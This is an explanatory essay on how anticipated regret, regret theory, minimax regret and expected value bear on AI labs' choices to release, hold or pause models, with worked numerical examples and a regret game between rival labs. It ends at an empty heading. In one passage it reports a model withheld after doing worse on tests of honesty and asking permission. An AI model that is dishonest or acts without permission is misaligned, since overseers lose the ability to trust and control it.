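# Anticipated regret in AI labs' decisions to release or pause models

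## The decisions labs face and what regret means

Anticipated regret is regret that a decision-maker expects to feel later and takes into account now. Economists and psychologists have studied it since the early 1980s, mostly in people who gamble, shop or face medical decisions. It is also relevant to AI labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models. Their managers decide when to release a model, hold it back or stop training, usually before they know how dangerous the model is or what their competitors are about to do.

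In an invented but ordinary case, a lab has finished a model that outperforms everything it sells. The safety team has run about half of its planned tests and found nothing alarming, but the tests for deceptive behaviour and for help with cyberattacks will take another six weeks, and rushing them would make them worse. The sales staff have heard that a rival will launch a similar model in three weeks, but nobody at the lab can check the rumour.

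### What the lab can do

The managers have five options, and the options differ in how much of each a lab can take back.

| Option | What the lab does | What it can reverse | What it cannot reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Opens the model to all customers, on servers the lab controls | Access: the lab can restrict or withdraw the model | What users did with it in the meantime |
| Staged release | Gives access to some users, or to smaller versions, before general release | Each step: the lab can widen access, narrow it or stop | Harm done by the early users; part of the head start |
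| Hold | Keeps the finished model from the public while work on it goes on | The hold itself: the lab can release on any day | The weeks that pass, and any first place a rival takes in them |
| Pause training | Halts or delays training for a set time or until a condition is met | The pause: training can resume | The time, for this model and for those that build on it |
| Publish the weights | Puts the model's parameters online for anyone to copy | Almost nothing | Every copy, including copies from which users strip the safeguards |

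Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model without the lab. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, delayed an open-weight model in July 2025 for more safety tests, he wrote, "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer*, 2025). His colleague Aidan Clark said, "This one can't be deprecated," meaning that OpenAI could not later retire it, as it retires models on its own servers (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). OpenAI could have ended the delay at any time, but it could not reverse the release, which Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, dates to 5 August.

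A lab that holds a model keeps all its other options, but a rival can take first place while it waits, and the lab can't get that back. Holding a model also removes less risk than it might seem. Developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, and outsiders know far less about how labs make those internal decisions than about public releases.

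In the invented case, training is over, so a pause would apply to the model's successor. Anthropic chose this kind of pause in November 2026, when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) that the company could extend the delay if its safety and security work had not gone far enough by January. Pacing is a milder idea, which means slowing the growth of model capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for pacing across the industry and against a general halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the delay.

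### Thresholds, safety cases and expected value

Most leading labs have written policies for such decisions, based on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as real help in building a biological weapon, that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt once a model reaches it. Ziosi and colleagues find that labs use these thresholds in different ways. Some treat them as points at which to withhold a model or stop developing it, while others treat them as a series of levels, each with its own set of safeguards. Many policies also leave out a safety margin for the chance that the tests understate what the model can do, which matters in the invented case because half the tests are missing.

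A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use. Other industries have long relied on safety cases, and a few AI developers now write them for particular risks. Some researchers want safety cases to also show that the probability of a catastrophe stays below an acceptable level for as long as the model is in use. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that the method suits a technology that changes so fast. A safety case cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, and a well-made one may create false confidence.

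Neither tool settles how much risk is worth taking. The standard answer from decision theory is expected value, the sum of an option's possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Put made-up numbers on the lab's choice. Releasing now is worth 10 if the model proves harmless and minus 100 if it does serious damage. Holding is worth 3 in either case, because the tests will catch the danger but the rival will take much of the market. If the chance of serious damage is 5 per cent, releasing has an expected value of 4.5 and beats holding. At 10 per cent it has an expected value of minus 1 and loses. The two options are level at a little over 6 per cent. That figure is the lab's release threshold, the highest estimated probability of serious harm at which it still releases. (A capability threshold, by contrast, concerns what a model can do.)

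The answer depends on whose gains and losses the managers count. A lab that counted only its own revenue would estimate the damage at far below 100 and would release the model even when the risk was much higher.

### Regret as a feeling and as a quantity

Zeelenberg and Pieters (2007), in *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0*, describe regret as the emotion people feel when they realise or imagine that they would be better off now if they had decided differently. They say regret requires that the person contributed to the outcome and that another decision would have led to a better one. People who feel regret also blame themselves and wish they could undo the choice.

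Decision theorists also use "regret" to mean the value the best option would have had, given how things turned out, minus the value of the option chosen. In the example, if the lab holds the model and the tests then show it to be harmless, the regret is 7, because releasing would have brought 10 and holding brought 3. If the lab releases the model and it does serious damage, the regret is 103, because holding would have brought 3 and releasing brought minus 100. If the lab picks the option that turns out better, the regret is zero.

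How much regret people feel does not always match regret as a quantity. Zeelenberg and Pieters borrow the example of someone who drives home from a party slightly drunk, arrives safely and regrets it the next morning. A manager who skipped the remaining tests without bad consequences could feel the same, although the regret as a quantity is zero. People also feel less regret over a decision they can justify, so a manager with a careful safety case may feel fairly calm about a loss of 103.

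Regret can look backwards or forwards. Early in 2025 a member of the public asked Altman whether OpenAI would publish model weights, and he said he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history", according to a copy of the exchange kept by the software developer Simon Willison. Altman did not use the word regret, but he was criticizing his own company's past choice, which is about as close as executives usually come to expressing it. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed. Companies have no feelings, so "a lab's regret" can only mean the regret of the people who make its decisions, and they may not all feel it.

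Anticipated regret affects a decision before it is made. Zeelenberg and Pieters adopt four conditions for it from the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann. People anticipate regret when no option is clearly the best, when bad consequences could start soon, when others who matter to them care about the decision, and when they expect new information about what they gained or lost. All four conditions apply to our lab's managers. Zeelenberg and Pieters give most weight to feedback, which is what a decision-maker later learns about how the rejected option would have turned out. If the lab holds its model back and the rival launches to great success, the lab's managers will get a fair idea of what they gave up, but they will not see the damage their own model would have done.

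Psychologists disagree on whether anticipated regret is an emotion or only a forecast of one. The distinction matters little for a release decision, since a forecast can influence the choice as much as an emotion can. Among formal accounts of choice, regret theory adds the expected feeling of regret to the value of each option. A decision-maker following the minimax regret rule chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, without using probabilities.

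### Emotions and motives that resemble regret

Several other states of mind could produce the same decisions, and people mix them up with regret in ordinary speech.

Disappointment follows when an outcome falls short of what someone expected, whoever or whatever caused it. Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues (2000), in *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies*, review experiments that distinguish it from regret. In one set, a person got a poor result either through their own choice or through a random procedure. Participants attributed more regret to the people who had chosen and more disappointment to those whose result was random. In another study, people recalled an episode of regret or disappointment and rated it on a nine-point scale. Those who recalled regret had felt a stronger urge to kick themselves (7.1 against 5.2), and those who recalled disappointment had felt more powerless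 (7.1 against 5.8). Still, each group also reported a fair amount of the feeling more typical of the other. Marcatto and Ferrante (2008), in *The Regret and Disappointment Scale*, doubted the usual ways of telling the emotions apart, so they tested them and offered a new questionnaire.

In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that was more capable than its predecessors but did worse on tests of honesty and of asking permission, as Zeff reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The company had grounds for disappointment because the result fell short of its plans, but its staff would regret the result only if they thought they should have trained the model differently.

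Guilt is harder to separate from regret, because it also involves responsibility. In *The Role of Interpersonal Harm in Distinguishing Regret From Guilt*, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans asked 50 people on a university campus to imagine that they had left their shoes on the bathroom floor and that someone had tripped over them in the dark and broken a foot. Half were told that they were the victim, and half that it was their mother. On a scale from 0 to 10, guilt averaged 5.3 when they hurt themselves and 7.8 when they hurt their mother. Regret averaged 6.3 and 7.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. So people feel guilt mainly about harm to others, but regret about harm to either others or themselves. When Amodei recalls the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all", he has in mind harm to the public, and guilt would be a natural name for what he wanted to avoid.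 A lab that only lost customers to a rival could regret its decision but would have little to feel guilty about.

Someone who fears blame is worried about other people's judgement. The test is whether the worry would remain if nobody ever found out. That test is hard to apply from outside, as Anthropic's delay in November 2026 shows. Nolan notes that more than 100 protesters had gathered at the company's headquarters on the day of its stock market debut, and that a coalition of critics had just declared that it was not a safe AI lab. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (quoted in Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Fear of blame and concern about harm would both predict a delay, so an outsider cannot infer the motive from the delay alone.

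Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. People judge the loss against what they already have, whereas in regret they compare the outcome with what another choice would have brought. Amodei writes that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. A loss-averse manager would feel more pain at giving up such a lead than pleasure at winning one, even without imagining a different decision.

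Fear of missing out is unease at the thought that others are enjoying something without you. Unlike regret, it doesn't require a decision that went wrong. OpenAI went for years without publishing an open-weight language model while other developers published theirs, and anyone there who simply wanted to join in had a fear of missing out. In his remark about history, Altman went further and found fault with OpenAI's own strategy. Envy of a successful rival is also related to regret. Zeelenberg and Pieters surveyed 472 students and found that those more prone to regret were also more prone to envy, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation fell to 0.11 once the researchers allowed for other traits, such as the habit of comparing oneself with others, so the two tendencies share roots but are not the same.

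All these studies used students, consumers or people on a campus, and mostly asked them about imagined or remembered events. They establish what the words mean to ordinary speakers, but not whether an executive with billions of dollars at stake feels the same things in the same proportions.

### The two feared regrets

The managers in the invented case face two possible regrets. Regret at being beaten comes from having held back when a rival released first and gained by it. Regret at causing harm comes from having released or trained a model that then did damage. Fear of the first pushes managers towards release, and fear of the second pushes them towards holding or pausing. Zeelenberg and Pieters distinguish regret aversion from risk aversion because anticipated regret can push people towards the riskier option as well as away from it.

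Together, these two fears might lead labs to the choices that expected value would recommend. If managers felt each regret in proportion to its size, 7 against 103 in the example, and weighted it by its likelihood, they would release and hold models at the same levels of risk as a colleague who used expected value alone. But they may not feel the regrets in proportion. A rival's launch is public and may be only three weeks away, while the damage from a model may come late, fall on strangers or never be traceable to the lab. If managers feared one of these vividly and the other only faintly, their threshold for release would shift.

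## How regret enters a choice: regret theory, minimax regret and expected value

Whether managers who fear one regret more vividly than the other choose well depends on how they turn their regrets into a decision. Decision theorists have developed several rules for this. One always leads to the option with the highest expected value, but the others can lead a lab to hold a model it would do better to release, or the reverse.

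One example illustrates all the rules. The lab does not know whether its model has a dangerous flaw or whether a rival is about to launch, so it faces three possible states. If there is no flaw, releasing is worth 10. Holding is worth 8 if no rival is close, because the lab loses only a few weeks of sales, and 0 if a rival is close and takes the market. If the model has a dangerous flaw, releasing is worth −50 and holding is worth 0, because the lab finds the flaw in testing. The last two columns show regret as a number.

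| State | Probability | Release | Hold | Regret after release | Regret after holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No flaw, rival close | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2. No flaw, no rival | 0.4 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 3. Dangerous flaw | 0.1 | −50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Releasing has an expected value of 5 + 4 − 5 = 4. Holding has an expected value of 3.2, all of it from the state with no rival. Releasing is therefore better by 0.8 in expected value.

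### Expected regret gives the same answer

Suppose the managers ignore the payoffs, multiply each figure in the two regret columns by its probability, and choose the option with the smaller total. The total is 0.1 × 50 = 5 for release and 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.8 for holding. They again choose release, and the margin is again 0.8.

The two methods agree in every choice of this kind, and the proof is short. Write pᵢ for the probability of state i, mᵢ for the payoff of the best option in that state, and xᵢ for the payoff of any option X. The regret of X in state i is mᵢ − xᵢ. Its expected regret is

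Σ pᵢ(mᵢ − xᵢ) = Σ pᵢmᵢ − Σ pᵢxᵢ

where Σ means adding up over all the states. The last sum is the expected value of X. The sum before it is what the lab could expect to earn if it always learned the state before choosing. That is 9 in the example, and it stays the same whichever option X stands for. Expected regret is therefore 9 minus expected value, which gives 5 for release and 5.8 for holding. The option with the least expected regret must be the option with the most expected value.

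The proof works for any number of states and options, as long as the lab's choice doesn't change the probabilities of the states. If a release would make the rival rush, the lab has to define the states more finely (for instance, "the rival will rush if we launch") before the argument applies.

A lab that anticipates regret therefore departs from expected value only when it weighs some regrets out of proportion to their size and probability.

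### Counting one regret twice

One way to make regret disproportionate to the payoff forgone is to give extra weight to one kind of regret. If the probability of a dangerous flaw rises to 0.15 and that of a close rival falls to 0.45, leaving 0.40 for neither, holding becomes clearly better, with an expected value of 3.2 against 1.0 for release. Without the extra weight, holding also has the lower expected regret, at 5.3 against 7.5 for release.

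Suppose the managers dread being beaten so much that they count that regret twice. The total for holding rises to 2 × 4.5 + 0.8 = 9.8, which is more than the 7.5 for releasing, so they release the model. They give up 2.2 in expected value, although nothing about the model or the market has changed. Multiplying the regret by 1.5 would be enough to change their decision.

Regret can also change the choice from release to holding. With the original probabilities, release was the better choice, but managers who gave double weight to regret at causing harm would get 10 for release and 5.8 for holding, and they would hold.

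Counting a regret twice has the same effect on a choice as misjudging probabilities. The managers who doubled their regret at being beaten chose as if the chance of a close rival were 62 per cent instead of 45, and the chance of a flaw 10 per cent instead of 15. Someone who saw only their decision to release the model could not tell whether they gave too much weight to the regret of being beaten or overestimated the chance of a close rival.

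### Regret theory

Regret theory also departs from proportional weighting, by giving large regrets more weight than their size alone would justify. *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bell, 1982) started from the finding that people often do not choose between gambles as standard theory says they should. The usual explanation was that consistency takes too much mental effort. Bell suggested that money might not fully describe what people get, since they may be willing to give some of it up to avoid regret. Bell also thought that a theory that includes regret might better predict what people will do and better guide what they should do.

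Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published much the same theory in the same year. In both versions, a person chooses option A over option B when

Σ pᵢ × Q(aᵢ − bᵢ) > 0

Here pᵢ is again the probability of state i, while aᵢ and bᵢ are what A and B are worth to the person in that state. Loomes and Sugden had in mind the satisfaction that an outcome would bring if it simply arrived, without anyone having chosen it. The difference aᵢ − bᵢ is the amount by which A turns out better than B, or worse if the number is negative. The function Q converts that gap into a weight in the decision, and it has three properties:

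- Q is increasing, so a wider gap always counts for more.
- Q is odd, meaning that Q(−x) = −Q(x). A gap counts as much against the option that loses by it as it counts for the option that wins.
- Q is convex for gains, meaning that its curve bends upwards. A gap of 20 counts for more than twice as much as a gap of 10. Economists call this property regret aversion.

Q combines the payoff with the feeling about it. Suppose choosing A brings aᵢ plus R(aᵢ − bᵢ), where R is positive when the person is glad of the choice and negative when they regret it. Choosing B brings bᵢ plus R(bᵢ − aᵢ). If d is the gap aᵢ − bᵢ, the first total minus the second is d + R(d) − R(−d), which is Q(d). Swapping A and B reverses the sign of this expression, so Q is odd. If the person feels neither gladness nor regret, R is zero, Q(d) equals d, and the rule reduces to expected value.

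In the lab's case, let A be release and B be holding, with the original probabilities. The gaps are 10, 2 and −50. A simple convex Q squares each gap and keeps its sign, so the sum is 0.5 × 100 + 0.4 × 4 − 0.1 × 2,500 = −198.4, and the lab holds. The regret from a dangerous flaw is five times as large as the regret from being beaten but one-fifth as likely, so the two cancel out under expected value. Squaring makes the larger regret count 25 times as much, and its lower probability no longer offsets that.

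A convex Q steers people away from the option with the largest possible regret, even when that option is the cautious one. Suppose the chance of a close rival were only 0.1 but being first were worth 50, while a flaw had a probability of 0.6 and caused a loss of only 10. Holding would have the higher expected value, 2.4 against 2 for release. But the expected squared regret would be 251.2 for holding and 60 for release, so a regret-averse lab would release the model.

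### Minimax regret

All these calculations need probabilities, which a lab may have no good way to estimate. Under the minimax regret rule, which doesn't use probabilities, the lab chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the example, the largest possible regret is 50 for release and 10 for holding, so the lab holds.

Leonard Savage, a statistician, proposed minimax regret in 1951 in a review of a book by Abraham Wald. Wald had studied maximin, under which a person chooses the option whose worst payoff is highest. Savage thought this too pessimistic, and the lab's example supports his objection. Suppose releasing a flawed model had a payoff of minus 5 instead of minus 50. Under maximin the lab would still hold, because minus 5 is worse than the zero it gets by holding, and it would hold even if being first were worth a million. Under minimax regret it would release,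 because it could regret a release by at most 5 and a hold by as much as 10.

The economist Charles Manski has defended minimax regret for decisions in which nobody has good grounds for assigning probabilities. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) makes this argument about missing data. Researchers often fill a gap by assuming that the cases they did not observe resemble those they did. Others choose a probability distribution by judgement, though they commonly have little basis for it. Manski calls the resulting confidence "incredible certitude". An option's largest regret is the furthest it could fall short of the best available choice, whatever the truth turns out to be, and calculating it requires no such assumption.

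The lab with half its tests unfinished has this problem. Its model has passed every test so far, but if the managers assume nothing about the rest, they know only that it would fail between none and half of the full set. Dominitz and Manski show that the width of such a range generally equals the share of the data that is missing. More tests of the kind already done would not narrow the range. The managers could put the failure rate near zero by assuming that the missing tests resemble the finished ones, but the missing tests cover deception and cyberattacks, and it is hard to see why those should resemble the others.

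A lab that ignores probabilities must choose carefully which possible states of the world to consider, because minimax regret leads to the same choice whether a dangerous flaw has a chance of one in ten or one in a billion. If managers leave the flaw out as too remote, they will release the model, but if they include every catastrophe anyone can imagine, they will never release anything. Dominitz and Manski say that an intelligent decision-maker lists a realistic set of states, without assuming knowledge they lack or ignoring credible information, but they admit that "realistic" is vague. They also do not claim that minimax regret is more intelligent than expected value or maximin.

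Minimax regret is attractive for a lab that can release in stages because it can favor a partial release. Suppose gains and damage are both proportional to the share of customers who get the model. If the lab releases to one-sixth of them, its regret is 8.3 whether a rival is close or the model has a dangerous flaw, so its largest regret is smaller than under a full release or a full hold. The calculation fails if a few early users could do all the damage by themselves, as they might with a model that helps to build weapons.

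### The objection from added options

Critics of regret-based rules point out that adding an option can change the ranking of the others even if nobody would choose the new one. For example, with the original probabilities, somebody at the lab might propose publishing the model's weights. If a rival is close, this would be worth 55, because every developer would build on the lab's model, which would shut out the rival. If the model has a dangerous flaw, it would be worth −500, because nobody could recall the copies.

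| | Release | Hold | Publish the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff: no flaw, rival close | 10 | 0 | 55 |
| Payoff: no flaw, no rival | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Payoff: dangerous flaw | −50 | 0 | −500 |
| Expected value | 4 | 3.2 | −18.5 |
| Expected regret | 27.5 | 28.3 | 50 |
| Expected squared regret | 1,262.5 | 1,514.1 | 25,000 |
| Largest regret | 50 | 55 | 500 |

Publishing is the worst option on every measure, yet adding it to the list makes managers who use squared regret or minimax regret release the model instead of holding it. They switch because publishing raises the best possible payoff with a close rival from 10 to 55, and holding falls further short of 55 than release does.

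The new option doesn't change the expected-value ranking of release and holding. It raises the expected regret of both by 22.5, so the gap between them stays at 0.8.

A defender of regret theory can reply that the managers really are in a different position. If they hold the model and the rival wins, they now know that they could have had 55, and they will feel worse than if that option had not existed. If feelings are part of the outcome, as Bell proposed, then the outcome has changed and the choice may reasonably change with it. That is a fair answer for a theory of how people behave, but it is less convincing for minimax regret, which its supporters recommend for reasons unrelated to feelings. They have to say that the distance from the best possible result depends on what is possible, and accept that adding an option can change the choice. This is awkward for a company, because an employee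 who wanted a release could bring it about by adding a reckless proposal to the agenda.

### The objection from cycles

A person with a convex Q can also prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, a cycle that standard theories of rational choice rule out. *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory* (Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue, 2010) describes a pattern of payoffs that produces such a cycle for any convex Q. The example here applies that pattern to three launch plans, with low, medium and high demand equally likely.

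| Plan | Low demand | Medium demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Y | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Z | 10 | 30 | 10 |

All three plans have the same expected value, 16.7. X does worse than Y by 10 when demand is low or medium, and better by 20 when it is high. With a convex Q, one gap of 20 outweighs two gaps of 10, so the managers prefer X to Y. They also prefer Z to X, because Z does worse by 10 at two demand levels and better by 20 at the third. By the same reasoning, they prefer Y to Z.

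The traditional objection to cyclic preferences is that people who hold them can lose all their money, through what economists call a money pump. Managers who had settled on Y would pay a small fee to switch to X, another to switch to Z, and a third to switch back to Y, leaving them with the option they started with and less money.

Loomes and Sugden (1987), in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, replied by extending the theory to choices among more than two options. They showed that people who follow it can have cyclic preferences over pairs without switching endlessly or paying for switches until they are bankrupt. The launch plans give an idea of why. If the managers consider all three together and measure regret against the best plan at each level of demand, each plan has possible regrets of 0, 10 and 20, all equally likely. The plans tie, so the managers have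 no reason to pay for a switch. Humphrey (1998), in *Non-transitive Choice*, mentions a simpler reply, that people with cyclic preferences can recognise a money pump and decline to take part.

Both replies depend on the managers seeing all the plans at once. If a board compared only two plans at a time and dropped the loser, the plan that came up last would win every time. The objection is therefore some reason to doubt regret theory as advice, at least for organisations that decide step by step. But it helps the theory as a description of behaviour, because a cycle is an unusual prediction that experimenters can look for.

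### What laboratory experiments have found

Regret theory also predicts that a choice can depend on which payoffs occur in the same state, because people compare the options state by state. Expected value depends only on each option's payoffs and their probabilities. Experimenters can test this prediction by rearranging the payoffs across states, without changing the odds of each gamble, and seeing whether people change their choices. Several early experiments found that they did.

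Starmer and Sugden (1993), in *Testing for juxtaposition and event splitting effects*, found a flaw in those experiments. Rearranging the payoffs had often also changed the number of states listed. People give an outcome more weight when it appears in two states than when it appears in one, even if its total probability is the same. In the lab's table, someone could replace "dangerous flaw, 0.1" with "cyberattack flaw, 0.05" and "bioweapon flaw, 0.05". Under regret theory this makes no difference, because the two weighted gaps add up to the original one, but real readers would probably worry more. Starmer and Sugden tested this effect, which they called event splitting, separately from the effect of rearranging payoffs, and concluded that it accounted for most of what had looked like regret. Humphrey confirmed this in *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects?* (1995), both for people who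 knew the probabilities in full and for people who did not.

Event splitting can have a large effect on choices. In *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, Guhling and Römeis (2026) ran an online experiment with 400 participants who played for real money, and registered their predictions in advance. When they split the state that favoured the safer option into two, the share of people choosing that option rose by about 19.5 percentage points. A further split added 6 or 7 points, and moving one of the pieces to the far right of the table lowered the share by about 9 points. The layout of a risk table could influence a manager in the same way, even if regret played no part.

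The evidence from cycles is more favourable to regret theory. Starmer and Sugden later offered people pairs from three options: a 30 per cent chance of £18, a 60 per cent chance of £8, and £4 for certain. Regret theory allows a cycle in only one direction, in which people choose the £8 gamble over the £18 gamble, the certain £4 over the £8 gamble, and the £18 gamble over the certain £4. Humphrey reports that 12.2 per cent of participants chose this way and 2.2 per cent chose the opposite way. With a display that controlled for event splitting, the figures were 11.1 and 3.3 per cent. Both differences were statistically significant, though most people's choices did not form a cycle.

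Humphrey was not satisfied with the control because different people had seen the two displays, and they had chosen differently even on a problem that was identical in both. The group with the controlled display seemed warier of risk, which could have hidden an effect of splitting. Humphrey then designed a new experiment that varied how often each payoff appeared, and found some effect of splitting but also a significant number of cycles that splitting could not explain. Regret theory fitted the results best, with the addition that people seem to cycle more when a table lines up the payoffs by state, so that they can compare the options at a glance. When each option has its own strip, the comparison is harder and people may anticipate less regret.

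Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024) strengthened the doubts in *Salience or event-splitting?*, which tested salience theory, the idea that people pay most attention to the states where the payoffs differ most. For choices between two options, salience theory and regret theory make the same predictions. One group of participants saw changes in how payoffs were paired along with changes in the number of states, as in earlier studies. Loewenfeld and Zheng found no consistent effect in a second group, which saw only the changes in pairing.

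### Measuring Q

Bleichrodt and colleagues instead measured the shape of Q directly. They recruited 55 students at a university in Barcelona and interviewed each one at a computer for about an hour. Every student received €15, and six chosen at random also played one of their choices for real. The team dropped one student who had not understood the tasks. In every question the two options paid different amounts in each of two states, so event splitting could not affect the answers.

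The measurement had two parts. In the first, each student chose between pairs of gambles until the computer had found a series of amounts, starting at €20, in which every increase was worth the same to that student. The average amounts were €20, €35, €48, €62, €77 and €93. These are almost evenly spaced, so each extra euro was worth nearly the same to the students.

In the second part, the students weighed a gap of one rung in a likely state against a wider gap in an unlikely one. If the likely state has a probability of three-quarters and the unlikely one a quarter, someone who follows expected value needs a wider gap of three rungs to balance the one-rung gap. The average student needed only 1.7 rungs in one round of measurement and 2 in another. Large gaps therefore counted more than in proportion to their size, as regret theory predicts.

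The team described the curve by its power, where 1 is a straight line and 2 is squaring. The average answers gave a power of 1.89 in the first round and 1.73 in the second, and the median student had a power of about 1.5 in both. In each round 35 students had a power above 1, while 6 had a power below 1 in the first round and 11 did in the second.

The study gives good evidence that Q is convex on average, but weaker evidence that regret is the reason. People who give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones, as prospect theory assumes, would produce the same curve without any regret. To distinguish the two explanations, Bleichrodt and colleagues asked a question with even odds, where regret theory predicts that a one-rung gap exactly balances another one-rung gap. They left seven students out of the analysis of Q because their answers strayed too far from that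 prediction. The remaining students' answers matched it, but this is less convincing because the poor matches had been removed. With everyone included, the result for the first round depended on which statistical test the team used. The study also reveals little about any individual, because the two measurements for the same person were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02.

*Regret theory and risk attitudes* (Somasundaram and Diecidue, 2017) also found that most people were averse to regret. On their reading, regret theory implies that regret-averse people should seek risk when a gain is unlikely and avoid it when a gain is likely, but their participants did not follow that pattern.

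Even a slight curve would change the lab's choice. With the original probabilities, the lab switches from releasing to holding once the power exceeds about 1.08, well below the median student's 1.5. The students played for up to about a hundred euros, and their choices could not hurt anyone else, so the comparison shows only how little regret aversion it takes to change a close decision.

If Q is convex, the managers must also give the regret of losing to a rival more extra weight before they would release the model. With the higher chance of a flaw, they released it if they counted that regret one and a half times. If they also weighted large regrets as the median student did, they would have to count it more than three and a half times. Q depends only on the size of a gap, so none of these experiments can show whether people give such extra weight to losing to a rival. Whether they do may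 depend on things the formula leaves out, such as whether the managers expect to learn what they missed.

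## Regret at being beaten: why a rival's move changes the choice

The rules in the previous section compare the options in every state, as if a lab always found out what it had missed. A lab that keeps a model to itself may never find out, because customers never get to try it. In most models of regret, people cannot regret missing a success they never hear about. Cerrone, Feri and Neary (2023) build on this condition in *Ignorance is bliss*, though they note that people use the word more loosely in ordinary speech, often saying they regret not doing something when they cannot know how it would have gone.

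Managers who hold back a model don't see how its release would have gone. A rival can give them an idea by releasing a similar model, as OpenAI did for managers at Anthropic and Google when it launched ChatGPT in 2022. Holding back a model therefore protects managers from regret over a missed success only while every rival holds back too.

### The regret game

Cerrone and colleagues turn the idea into a game. Each player chooses between a safe option, whose payoff everyone knows, and a risky one, which may turn out better or worse. All players choose at the same time, and the risky option turns out the same way for everyone who takes it. For a lab, holding is the safe option and releasing the risky one. The payoffs are:

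- **Release, and it succeeds:** the high payoff.
- **Release, and it fails:** the low payoff, minus κ times the gap between the safe payoff and the low one.
- **Hold, when a release would have failed:** the safe payoff.
- **Hold, when a release would have succeeded:** the safe payoff, minus φ times κ times the gap between the high payoff and the safe one.

κ is the weight a player puts on regret, and φ is the probability that a player who holds will learn how a release would have gone. φ is 0 if no other player releases, rises with each one that does, and reaches 1 when all of them have. The model leaves out any pleasure at having chosen well.

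Suppose holding yields 5, releasing yields 12 or 0 with equal probability, and κ is 1. If the rival holds, a lab that also holds gets 5 and learns nothing more. If the lab releases instead, it gets 12 half the time. The other half, it gets 0 and regrets the 5 it could have had, which lowers its payoff to −5. The average is 3.5, so the lab holds.

If the rival releases, releasing is still worth 3.5, but the value of holding falls to an average of 1.5, so the lab releases too. The payoff from holding is still 5 if the rival's launch fails. If the launch succeeds, the lab regrets the 7 it missed, and its payoff falls to −2.

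| | Rival holds | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Lab holds | 5 | 1.5 |
| Lab releases | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both labs hold and one in which both release. In each, neither lab would gain by changing its choice alone. Both equilibria exist only when the payoff from a successful release is in a middle range. With even odds and a safe payoff of 5, a lab will release only if success is worth at least 10 when its rival is releasing, or at least 15 when its rival is holding. Below 10, both labs hold whatever the other does, and above 15, both release.

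Each lab would prefer the equilibrium in which both hold, where it gets 5, to the one in which both release, where it gets 3.5. But a lab that cares less about regret, with a κ below 0.4, releases even when its rival is holding, and a rival with a κ of 1 then releases too. With more than two labs, the rest release once enough others have. In the example, a lab switches to releasing when its chance of learning the outcome passes about 43 per cent. If there were five labs, and that chance equalled the share of the other four that had released, two releases would be enough to make the remaining three release.

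### What a rival's release corrects and what it leaves out

Without regret, releasing is worth 6 on average and holding 5. A lab that holds because its rival is holding therefore gives up expected value to avoid regret. When the rival releases, the lab can regret either choice, in proportion to how far its payoff falls short of the other's. Releasing then beats holding by 2, which is the original difference of 1 multiplied by 1 + κ. This scaling applies to any payoffs and any κ, as long as regret is linear and the lab is sure to learn the outcome. It does not change the sign of the difference, so the lab again ranks the options by its own expected payoff.

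In this model, a rival's release removes a reason for caution that depended on the lab not knowing how a release would turn out. The fear of being beaten therefore does not lead the lab to make a bet that is bad by its own standards.

The lab's payoff leaves out harm to outsiders. Suppose a failed release also does damage worth 10 to people outside the company. With that damage included, releasing is worth 6 − 5 = 1 on average, and holding is worth 5. A lab with no rival would hold for reasons unrelated to the public, and the public would be better off. Once a rival released, the lab would release too, which would be best for the lab but worse for everyone together.

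The game also leaves out lost market share. In it, a rival's release only gives the other lab information, whereas real rivals also take customers. Suppose a successful release were worth only 8, so that releasing was worth 4 on average. A lab with a κ of 1 would now hold even if its rival released, by 3.5 to 1.5. But if the rival's launch also cut the value of holding from 5 to 3, even a lab that felt no regret would release, by 4 to 3. It would be responding to a material loss of 2 from holding. Outsiders would see the same behavior here as in the original game, a lab that held until its rival moved.

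The result also depends on regret being linear. If regret grows faster than the gap in payoff, as the measurements in the previous section suggest, a rival's release can lead a lab to take a bet that is worse on average than holding. Suppose holding is worth 5, and a release has a one in ten chance of being worth 45 and is otherwise worth nothing. The release is worth 4.5 on average, so holding is better. But a lab that held and watched its rival succeed would have missed out on 40, while a lab that released and failed would have lost only 5. If managers square those gaps before weighting them by their chances, the regret from holding is 160 and the regret from releasing is 22.5, so they release.

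### Do people behave as the game predicts?

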